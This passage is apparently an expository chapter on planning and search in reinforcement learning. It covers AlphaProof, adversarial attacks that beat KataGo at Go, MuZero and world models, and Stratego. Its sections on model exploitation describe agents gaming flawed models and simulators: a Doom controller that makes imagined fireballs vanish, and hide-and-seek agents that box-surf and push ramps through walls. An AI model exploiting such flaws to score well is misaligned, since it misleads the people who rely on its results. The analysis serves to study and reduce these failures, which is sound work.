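AlphaZero's method can work outside board games if another system can take the place of the exact rules. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can do this. Lean is a formal language for writing proofs, and its software checks every step and rejects invalid ones. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user might first write the numbers as 2m and 2n. Lean accepts this and displays what remains to be proved, which is that 2m + 2n is even. The statements that still need proof are like a position in chess, a proof step is like a move, and a complete proof is like a win.

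Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, AlphaProof, in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. According to DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it combines AlphaZero's learning algorithm with a language model, a network trained to predict text. The network has about three billion adjustable numbers and guides a tree search through possible proof steps. A chess program can list every legal move, but a proof step can take infinitely many forms, so AlphaProof's network also has to propose which steps to consider.

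AlphaProof also needed many problems to practise on, so another AI model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million statements in Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A companion system for geometry solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

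A proof checker limits the damage from the network's errors. If AlphaProof's network misjudges an approach, the search wastes time, but Lean will still reject a false proof. A Go program usually has to move long before its search reaches the end of the game, so a bad estimate can determine what it plays.

Lean guarantees only that a proof is correct for the formal statement, so if the translation is wrong, AlphaProof may produce a valid proof of a different problem. The translation model succeeded on the first attempt with 60% of a representative set of Olympiad problems.

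### Whether the search aims at winning

AlphaZero's reward is the result of the game, but most of its simulations stop before the game ends, so the network provides their score. This has led to a dispute about what the program as a whole is optimizing.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that training a system on a reward does not show that the finished system aims at that reward. He thinks most of AlphaZero's power comes from learned evaluations, which the search builds on. Those evaluations might favour winning or something that went along with winning in training, such as capturing pieces. Turner would accept that the reward was the main target if most of the program's power came from searching on the reward itself.

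A critic of Turner's view replies that tree search converges on the reward as the tree grows. A large enough tree would contain the whole game, with a real win, loss or draw at the end of every branch, so the network's errors would no longer matter. On this view, the network is a cache of approximate answers that the search would otherwise have to work out again. The critic adds that Go programs with tree search give up territory when ahead, to make the win safer, and take big risks when behind. This makes sense if the program is maximizing its chance of winning, because the reward doesn't depend on the margin.

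The critic is right about the limit, but a search in the opening of a chess game falls far short of it. In a simple endgame, the search may reach checkmate along many lines, and real results can then outweigh the estimates. So how well Turner's account fits depends on the position and the length of the search.

The programs' style of play is less useful for deciding between the two views. AlphaZero sacrifices pieces for long-term advantage, which is evidence that its network does not value captures for their own sake. But training adjusts the network's value estimates to predict wins, so an accurate network would favour the same sacrifices with little search. The Elo gap has a similar weakness as evidence because the searches behind it also relied on learned estimates.

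The views differ most clearly when the network is badly wrong about a position. If search converges quickly, a moderate increase in the amount of search should correct the mistake. Attacks on Go programs have tested this.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo uses exact rules, a network with policy and value outputs, and Monte Carlo tree search.

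The adversary trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself. Its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. After this training, it could beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could not change the outcome, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

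A repeat of the attack found a more serious weakness. The second adversary, whose training took 14% as much computation as KataGo's, gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring and then captures the whole group. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

KataGo's losses to the adversary fell only slowly as it searched more. Wang and colleagues measured search in visits, which correspond roughly to simulations. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games. With 4,096 visits per move, which make it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3%. It still lost 82% with a million visits and 72% with ten million, at which point a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two results come from 50 games each, so the difference between them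 could be chance, but both are clearly below 97.3%.

These results partly support both sides of the dispute. More search corrected some of the network's mistakes, as the critic's argument implies. But the adversary still won most games against about 2,400 times as much search (ten million visits instead of 4,096). At any practical amount of search, the learned estimates influenced the result more than the search did.

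KataGo simulated the rules without error, so the mistake must come from what it had learned. Its value estimates are wrong in the same direction for many positions with a ring, so averaging them does not cancel the errors. Using its own policy to predict the opponent's moves probably makes the problem worse. That policy may give little weight to the moves that lead to the capture, leaving few simulations to explore them.

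Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing its activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but a few parts of the 26th layer responded very differently. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the activity of those parts.

The weakness extends beyond one program and one adversary. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games, learned the method and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. Others have used the method against several other strong Go programs. Wang and colleagues also cite an attack by Timbers and colleagues that beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues did not test their own attack on strong programs in other games, and they caution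 that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### Defences against the attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's training program started 0.08% of its practice games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. The original adversary then won none of its 50 games against a retrained network that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it started winning again with a slightly different version of the attack.

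In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks that had practised more on such positions. They also tried a more intensive defence with nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo learned to resist the latest adversary, and then the adversary learned to beat the new KataGo. The table gives the results against the defended networks.

| Defended network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
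|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

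The rows come from different networks and adversaries, so they do not form a single trend. In the one pair of rows that differs only in the amount of search, the adversary's win rate fell from 47% to 17.5%, though the second figure comes from just 40 games.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones. To recover, KataGo needs to capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that move. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's inputs mark the moves the rule makes illegal, but the network had not learned what the rule implied in this situation. As KataGo searches more, the gift attack loses effectiveness faster than the ring attacks do.

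After the nine rounds of training, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in most games when it used at least a modest amount of search. But Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network, and it won 81% of games against that network at 512 visits. More search still made attacks harder, since beating the defended network at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much computation as beating it at 256.

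As a last defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, so it might have had trouble with a ring that covers much of the board. They trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but ring attacks beat it too.

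They regard self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that practises only against copies of itself may rarely meet positions that neither player would try to create, so it has little chance to learn to judge them. When it searches, it also predicts its opponent's moves with the policy it learned from those games.

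## Planning with a learned model, and the errors that search exploits

Nobody can write exact rules for how a parcel slides when a robot arm pushes it, so an agent that plans in such settings has to learn its world model from experience. Some of the model's predictions will be wrong. KataGo planned with the exact rules of Go, so its mistakes came from its learned estimates. With a learned model, the search may also compare futures that could never happen.

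MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, keeps the tree search but learns the model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it on Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari 2600 games.

### MuZero's three functions

MuZero's model has three parts, all of them neural networks. The representation function, h, turns recent observations into an internal state, which is a large array of numbers. In Go, the observations are the last eight board positions, and in Atari they are the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them. The dynamics function, g, takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. The prediction function, f, takes an internal state and produces a policy and a value estimate, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. For one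 imagined step:

s⁰ = h(observations)

r¹, s¹ = g(s⁰, a¹)

p¹, v¹ = f(s¹)

Here, a¹ is the first imagined action, r¹ the predicted reward, p¹ the policy and v¹ the value. To look three actions ahead, the program applies h once and g three times. Only h receives real observations, so every later step depends on earlier predictions.

The search works much as it does in AlphaZero, but it also has to count rewards along the way, because an Atari player scores points throughout the game. A simulation that goes l steps deep therefore backs up this estimate to the root:

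G = r¹ + γr² + … + γˡ⁻¹rˡ + γˡvˡ

MuZero uses a discount factor γ of 0.997 in Atari. If a three-step simulation predicts rewards of 0, 10 and 0 and then a value of 50, the estimated return is about 59.5.

To train the model, MuZero encodes the first observation from a stretch of recorded play and feeds in the actions that the agent took over the next five steps. At each step, training compares the predicted reward with the real one. The policy target is the same as in AlphaZero, and so is the value target in board games. In Atari, the value target is the sum of the real rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that. Training adjusts all three functions together to reduce the total error.

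AlphaZero uses the rules of the game throughout its search, but MuZero gets a list of legal moves only for the current position. Deeper in the tree, MuZero's search can consider illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result.

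In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of impossible future in a search tree for Gomoku, where the first player to place five stones in a row wins. One branch put a stone on an occupied point, and another let White complete a row after Black had already won. The impossible row didn't change the value estimate, which still favoured Black. On average, the estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

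### What the internal state can leave out

Many earlier learned models predicted every pixel of the next screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that planning with such models takes too much computation in large problems, and that more compact models still spent most of their capacity on detail that might not matter. MuZero's internal state only has to support good predictions of rewards, values and policies. Its training doesn't require that state to match the real state of the game or to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

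This is enough for planning because the choice depends only on how the futures score. If the delivery robot's model predicts the right score for each route, the robot will choose the right route even if the model represents every house as a grey box. Researchers call this property value equivalence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the formal definition to Grimm and colleagues, who fix a set of policies and a set of value functions. A model qualifies if, for every policy and every value function v in those sets, it gives the same average as the real environment:

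average of r + γv(s′) in the model = average of r + γv(s′) in reality

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that fewer models qualify as the two sets grow, until only an exact model of the environment remains. A small model may therefore be good enough for a few policies and useless for others.

Suppose the delivery robot always takes the detour when it finds the bridge blocked. Its model correctly assigns the detour a value of 6 but assigns waiting a value of 12, when the true value is 3. The model is still value equivalent for the robot's current policy, because that policy never waits. But a search that uses the model to compare the two options will choose to wait. MuZero can make this kind of mistake because, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes, it trains its model on sequences that its own behaviour produced.

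Guei and colleagues trained an extra network to redraw the screen from MuZero's internal states, to see what those states contain. The redrawn Go boards were accurate for familiar positions. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the ball was missing, yet the agent still scored 359 points, compared with 383 for an agent trained without the extra network. The internal state may still contain the ball's position. The ball covers only a few pixels, so the extra network could leave it out with little increase in error.

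MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, while using less computation for each position in the search tree. On Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent, and it beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. The 2019 version predicts a single next state for each action, so it cannot directly represent chance, and it was not applied to games with hidden information, such as poker.

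### Training a policy on imagined futures

Dreamer, a family of agents that began in 2019, uses a learned model for background planning. It trains a policy on imagined sequences of events and does not search when it acts.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version of Dreamer, the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. Minecraft places the player in a new, randomly generated world each time, and experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Every Dreamer agent trained for the paper found diamonds within 100 million steps, while several strong rival methods got as far as an iron pickaxe but never found one. Unlike MuZero, Dreamer learns its internal states mainly by reconstructing what it observes and less from rewards, so its model has to keep some detail that the current task doesn't need.

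*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone. Its world model has two billion parameters. Dreamer 4 did substantially better than an earlier OpenAI agent trained on recordings, while using a hundredth as much data. It also beat policies trained only to copy the recorded players, so practice inside the world model added something that the recordings alone could not supply. That practice includes actions the recorded players never took, and the model has the least data for predicting the results of those actions.

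*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that using a trained policy also takes less computation than the repeated simulations MuZero runs for each decision.

### Planning a few steps, then planning again

Model predictive control is a form of decision-time planning that engineers have long used to control machines. The planner searches for a good sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out only the first, observes the result and searches again. For a robot with a picture of the goal, the search might look for the sequence that minimizes this distance:

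‖ predicted state after actions a₁, …, a_H − state encoded from the goal picture ‖

H is the horizon. A common method is to sample many action sequences at random, keep those that end closest to the goal, sample new sequences that resemble them, and repeat a few times.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 supports this kind of planning on real robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes first training a network on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions, and then using less than 62 hours of robot video to train a second model, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. Given a picture of the goal, V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed objects with arms in two laboratories without further training. Planning is much faster because the model predicts internal states instead of pixels. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports about 16 seconds per action, against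 four minutes for a comparable planner that generates images.

Several groups have since built on this approach. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) tested a model that represents a scene as separate objects, and compared it with V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's model, on four families of robot-arm tasks. In *Fast-JEPA* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues reorganized the prediction step so that the planner can compare action sequences faster. They tested it on four standard tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into position, and on harder tests in which conditions change or the agent faces a deadline.

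| Planner | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Four families of robot-arm tasks | 35.2% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 with a new predictor | The same tasks | 58.3% |
| Slot-JEPA | The same tasks | 86.1% |
| Fast-JEPA | Four standard tasks | 96.5% |
| Fast-JEPA | Changed conditions | 73.8% |
| Fast-JEPA | Deadlines | 87.7% |

The robot-arm results show how much prediction quality matters. The version with the new predictor encoded images and measured distance to the goal the same way as V-JEPA 2.1, so its 23-percentage-point gain came from predicting the effects of actions better. V-JEPA 2.1 never succeeded at the placing tasks, while Slot-JEPA succeeded in 76.7% of attempts.

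*RoboJEPA* (2026) found that success on real robot arms rose with model size and generally fell as the tasks became more complex, though even very small models sometimes succeeded. The tasks are also difficult for robots that act from a trained policy. One comparison policy, π0.5, succeeded in 53% of attempts to pick up and place an object but never at a task that required lifting one.

### How small errors compound

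A learned model predicts the distant future by feeding its own predictions back into itself. If each step is right 99% of the time and one wrong step spoils the rest, a 50-step prediction has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of being right. Over 100 steps, the chance falls to 37%. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9% would raise the 50-step figure to 95%.

The calculation assumes that every error is equally likely and equally serious, but real errors vary in both respects. Some wrong predictions don't affect the choice. A robot that mispredicts the colour of a passing car will still reach the customer. Other errors lead to more errors, because the model may then have to predict from a state unlike any in its training data.

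Guei and colleagues measured this build-up of errors in five games by comparing MuZero's predicted states with what actually happened. The errors generally grew with the number of steps, but less in Go and Gomoku than in the Atari games, which have more complex screens. In Atari, the screens reconstructed from predicted states stayed close to the real ones for five steps, which was as far ahead as MuZero was trained to predict, and then got much worse. In some games the errors eventually levelled off, so assuming a fixed chance of failure at each step is too pessimistic.

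### How search selects errors

Search makes prediction errors worse in another way, which can happen even over a single step. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans, all of them really worth 0. Its estimates contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. The noise averages out to about zero across all the plans, but the agent chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which will be about 2.5 on average. This overestimate grows as the agent compares more plans.

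| Plans compared | Average estimate for the best-looking plan | True worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0 |

When plans differ in true value, more search can increase the overestimate and still lead to a better choice. Suppose the true values vary as much as the noise. The best-looking of 100 plans then appears to be worth about 3.5 but is really worth about 1.8. With 1,000 plans, those figures rise to about 4.6 and 2.3.

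More search does harm when the model is much less accurate about some plans than about others. Suppose an agent considers ten familiar plans, each worth 1, and its model estimates their values to within about 0.1. The best of them will appear to be worth about 1.15. The agent also considers some unfamiliar plans that are worth 0, but its estimates of these are typically off by about 1. If there are five unfamiliar plans, at least one will look better than all the familiar ones about half the time. If there are 100, the agent will almost certainly choose a plan worth 0 over one worth 1.

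Model exploitation occurs when search selects a plan because the model wrongly predicts that the plan will go well. This can happen even when the search procedure works correctly, because it looks for high-scoring plans and some of the highest scores are errors.

### Tests of planning with MuZero

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much MuZero gains from search by removing search from different parts of the agent. The eight tasks included Atari games, Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the control of simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is a random policy's score and 100% is the full agent's.

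| Search used to improve the policy | Search used to act in training | Search used to act in tests | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit came during training, where search gave the policy better moves to imitate and better games to learn from. Search at test time added about ten points, though it mattered much more in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Deep search was often unnecessary. Agents trained with search trees only two steps deep performed reasonably well even in Sokoban and Go.

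Giving the trained agents more search sometimes made them worse. Their median score fell by 4.7 points when they used 625 simulations per action instead of the 10 to 50 they normally used in these tasks. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that compounding errors in the model may be the cause. When they replaced the learned model with the real simulator, scores in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the median gain across tasks was only about two points. Even these gains may be inflated, because the simulator gave the agents information that players can't see, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

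Hamrick and colleagues also tried breadth-first search, which examines every available action before looking deeper, and performance collapsed even when the agents planned with the real simulator instead of a learned model. In Sokoban, which has five actions, using five simulations to try each action once and then taking the one with the highest estimated value worked much worse than following the policy without search. The likely reason is that the value function was inaccurate for actions the policy rarely took, so the search kept finding bad actions with high estimates. MuZero's usual search mostly avoids such actions because the policy gives them little weight.

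In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested the world model more directly. They trained MuZero to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and play Breakout, then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned. The predictions were very accurate for one or two steps but got steadily worse over longer horizons, even for actions the agent would usually take.

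They were worse still for unfamiliar behaviour. He and his colleagues listed every sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four actions in the other two. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. The researchers also tested how well a model from early in training could evaluate the better policies that the same agent learned later. The errors were large in the pole and spacecraft tasks. An agent with such a model could search for a long time without recognising a better policy.

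He and colleagues then let the agent plan without guidance from its policy, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising at first. They also removed the value network, to isolate the contribution of the world model. This unguided search failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. It partly worked in the pole task, but far less well than the same search with an exact model. Restoring the policy's guidance helped a lot, and planning then outperformed the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though not in Breakout.

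These tests were harsher than normal play because the full MuZero agent also has a value network. With that network, planning clearly beat the policy alone in all three tasks. The learned model can therefore be useful without being accurate enough to support a search on its own. He et al. suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the agent a richer way to compute its policy and values.

How much extra search helps depends on the game. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to 100 times as long per move as it had in training, and it still kept pace with a search that used the exact rules. In Atari, the average score stopped improving at around 100 simulations and then declined slightly. Guei and colleagues found a similar difference between games with much smaller networks. More simulations made their agents stronger at Go and Gomoku and had no effect in Pong, but scores in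 Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell when the number of simulations reached the thousands.

Part of the explanation is that averaging values, as AlphaZero does, can also reduce the errors of a learned model. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that the value estimates along an imagined line of play were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so their average was more accurate than a single estimate. In Pong, the errors tended to be in the same direction and averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed small enough for the agent to play well.

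### Agents that exploited a simulator

An agent that practised the video game Doom inside a learned model is a clear case of model exploitation. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the experiment in 2018, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts it. One network compressed each screen into a short code, another learned to predict the next code, and a small controller trained entirely on the predictions. In the game, monsters shoot fireballs at the player.

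In early trials, the controller found a way to move that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it disappear. This doesn't work in the real game, so a policy that relies on it scores well in the model and fails outside it. The controller also had access to the model's internal states, which made the flaws easier to find. Training had selected the policy that exploited the model, and the controller did no search when it acted, so agents like Dreamer can exploit a model too.

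Hand-written simulators also have faults. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. The hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes and walls, and the seekers learned to climb over them with ramps. Later, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet weren't on the ground. The hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at just the right angle would pass through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

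These agents competed in the simulator, so the tricks did win games. They would become errors if someone used the same simulator to plan for robots in a real room. A search through millions of plans could easily find box-surfing, and the simulator would predict that it works.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to predict fewer steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a five-step prediction has about a 95% chance of being right at every step, and a value function can estimate what comes after that. Hamrick and colleagues' results with two-step trees suggest that shorter predictions reduce performance only slightly on many tasks. But a short horizon makes the agent rely more on its value function, or whatever else it uses to score the last predicted state.

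That measure can be misleading if the goal is far away. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested planners that looked five steps ahead on simulated robot tasks, with targets either five or twenty steps away. The learned model gave useful guidance only for targets near the point where its predictions stopped. To put a cup on a high shelf, for example, a robot arm must first reach down to the cup, and a planner that looks only a few steps ahead may score this as moving away from the goal.

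An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same job. Averaging their predictions reduces the errors they don't share. In the example of 100 worthless plans, averaging five models with independent errors would cut the apparent worth of the best plan from 2.5 to about 1.1. But models trained on the same data tend to make some of the same mistakes. If half of the variance in the errors is common to all five, the best plan will still appear to be worth about 1.9.

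Disagreement within an ensemble also gives a rough measure of uncertainty, which the planner can subtract from each plan's score:

adjusted score = average prediction − k × spread of the predictions

Suppose k is 2 and the spread matches the noise in the earlier example with familiar and unfamiliar plans. The penalty lowers the score of the best of the 100 unfamiliar plans from 2.5 to 0.5, but lowers the best familiar plan's score only from 1.15 to 0.95, so the agent makes the right choice. With 10,000 unfamiliar plans, the best of them would score about 1.9 after the penalty, and the agent would again choose wrongly. A larger penalty would prevent this, but it would also reject more good unfamiliar plans. No penalty based on disagreement can help where all the models make the same wrong prediction.

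MuZero's policy has a similar effect without measuring uncertainty. It steers the search towards actions that the agent often takes, for which the model has the most training data. In the pole task, He and colleagues found smaller prediction errors when the policy guided the search than when the search was free. But this guidance also makes the agent less likely to discover a plan very different from its current behaviour, which is often the reason for searching.

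Replanning deals well with errors that build up gradually. Suppose the delivery robot's wheels slip 2 cm to the left for every metre it travels, and its model doesn't predict this. If the robot plans a 20-metre drive and carries it out without checking its position, it ends up 40 cm off course. If it checks its position and replans after every metre, it is never much more than 2 cm off. This works only if planning is fast enough. An arm that needs 16 seconds to choose each action can't respond to an object that is rolling away, which is why Zhang and colleagues measured planning speed and tested their agent against deadlines.

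Replanning does not by itself correct an error in the model. If the robot's model wrongly predicts that a locked gate will open, the robot can drive up to the gate, fail to get through, plan again and choose the same gate. It has to learn from the failure by adding the experience to its training data.

Fresh data is especially useful against model exploitation because the agent's own plans lead it to the places where the model is too optimistic. Each failed attempt provides data about an error that affected a decision. An agent that trains only on recordings, as Dreamer 4 did, doesn't get this data unless someone records what happens when it acts. Correcting errors this way also requires the agent to make each mistake at least once, which may be acceptable in a video game but not for a robot working near people.

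Even then, correcting one error may leave the search free to find another. Before the hide-and-seek agents learned to surf on boxes, their arena had no boundary, and the hiders won by running away with a wall indefinitely. The researchers enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it, but the agents then found the faults in the simulated physics.

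## Stratego with and without search

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, so a search can start from the true state of the game. In Stratego, each player's pieces are hidden from the other. Two strong Stratego programs differ in whether they search. DeepNash, which DeepMind published in 2022, picks its moves from a trained policy without searching. Ataraxos, a later and stronger program from four American universities, searches before every move.

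### The game

Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a 10-by-10 board. Most pieces have a rank, up to the Marshal at 10. The players take turns moving one piece, and when a piece moves onto an enemy's square, the players reveal both pieces and the lower rank leaves the board. If the ranks are equal, both pieces leave. However, a Spy beats the Marshal if the Spy attacks, and a Bomb, which cannot move, beats every attacker except a Miner. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag, which also cannot move, or by leaving the opponent without a legal move.

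*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Ataraxos, reports that a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways. In Texas hold'em, the form of poker that AI researchers have studied most, an opponent can hold only 1,326 hands. Stratego games also often last hundreds of moves. The DeepNash paper, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), estimates that the game tree has about 10^535 nodes, 10^175 times as many as Go's.

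### Why ordinary lookahead fails

A simple way to search with hidden information is to guess the hidden pieces, search as if the guess were true, repeat this for many guesses and average the scores. This can give the wrong answer even if every guess has the right probability.

Suppose a player has one piece left that can attack, and two hidden enemy pieces are within reach. One is the Flag and the other is a Bomb, and either could be on the left. Attacking the Flag wins the game (worth 1), and attacking the Bomb loses it (worth 0). The player could also make a safe move worth 0.7, or wait a turn and then attack.

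| Option | Score if the Flag is on the left | Score if the Flag is on the right | Planner's average | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack left now | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attack right now | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait, then attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Safe move | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Within each guess, the search has full information, so after waiting it always attacks the Flag. The real player learns nothing by waiting and will attack the Bomb half the time. The planner therefore waits instead of making the safe move. The same calculation gives the same answer on the next turn, so it may keep waiting until the game is drawn.

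The mistake comes from doing two operations in the wrong order:

planner's value = average over arrangements of (best later move's score)

true value = best later move's (average score over arrangements)

The first quantity is never smaller than the second, so the planner's estimate is either correct or too optimistic. More guesses don't remove the error, because it is systematic. Game theorists call this error strategy fusion, since the planner fuses different plans for situations the player cannot tell apart.

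The same error makes the planner treat information as worthless. Suppose the player could sacrifice a minor piece to identify the enemy Flag, and would then win with a slightly reduced value of 0.9. This is the best option available, but the planner scores it below waiting because it assumes the player will identify the Flag without the sacrifice.

### Why players bluff

Making the planner choose one move for all the arrangements it cannot tell apart fixes the Flag example but not the whole problem. Sokota and colleagues explain that the value of a move under hidden information also depends on what the player would have done in other situations, such as with a different piece.

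Suppose a player's hidden piece is standing near an enemy Colonel, and the opponent thinks it equally likely to be a Marshal or a Scout, one of the weakest pieces. The player can leave the Colonel alone and score 0, or chase it. If the player chases and the opponent retreats, the player gains 1 point. If the opponent attacks instead, the player gains 2 points with a Marshal and loses 1 with a Scout. The player should always chase with a Marshal, but it is harder to work out how often to chase with a Scout.

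| How often the player chases with a Scout | Chance that a chaser is a Marshal | Opponent's best reply | Player's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | Retreat | 0.5 |
| Half the time | 67% | Either | 0.75 |
| Always | 50% | Attack | 0.5 |

With the same pieces on the board, chasing with the Scout gains a point if the opponent expects no bluffs and loses a point if the opponent expects constant bluffing. Bluffs also make the Marshal more valuable, because an opponent who suspects a bluff will sometimes attack the Marshal. The player has to choose at random when to bluff, because an opponent who could predict the bluffs would attack only those.

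If the player bluffs half the time and the opponent attacks half the time, neither can do better by changing policy alone. Such a pair of policies is called a Nash equilibrium. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) say in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, their summary of the DeepNash work, that a perfect Stratego player could never do worse than a 50% win rate over time.

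A planner that always takes the highest-scoring move cannot find this balance. When it rarely bluffs, bluffing scores highest, so it would switch to bluffing every time. Once the opponent adapts, bluffing scores lowest, and the planner would stop bluffing altogether.

The poker programs DeepStack and Libratus, which beat professional players in the late 2010s, avoided both problems by planning from what both players could see. They tracked the probability of every hand each player might hold and worked out a policy for all those hands together, including how often to bluff with each. The computation this method needs grows with the number of possible hands. A program applying it to Stratego at a billion arrangements a second would need about 3 × 10^16 years to go through one player's starting arrangements once.

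### How DeepNash learns

DeepNash avoids the problem by not searching. It also has no belief model, which would predict hidden facts from what a player has observed. Perolat and colleagues call it "model-free" because it makes no explicit attempt to model the opponent's hidden pieces, and they argue that such modelling would be ineffective early in the game, when a player has seen almost nothing. They also judged the game tree too large for Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses. DeepNash's network takes in the board and the game history and outputs a probability for each move. The program then picks a move at random according to those probabilities.

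The hard part is training that policy. Self-play works well for chess but can fail to converge when the best policy is random. In matching pennies, the simplest example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player shows heads too often, the second learns to show tails. The first then switches to tails, and the second to heads. In equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half, but ordinary learning can circle around this equilibrium indefinitely.

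DeepNash uses a learning rule called Regularised Nash Dynamics, which repeats three steps. It begins with a reference policy for each player and changes the reward:

r′ = r − λ log[π(a) / π_ref(a)] + λ log[μ(b) / μ_ref(b)]

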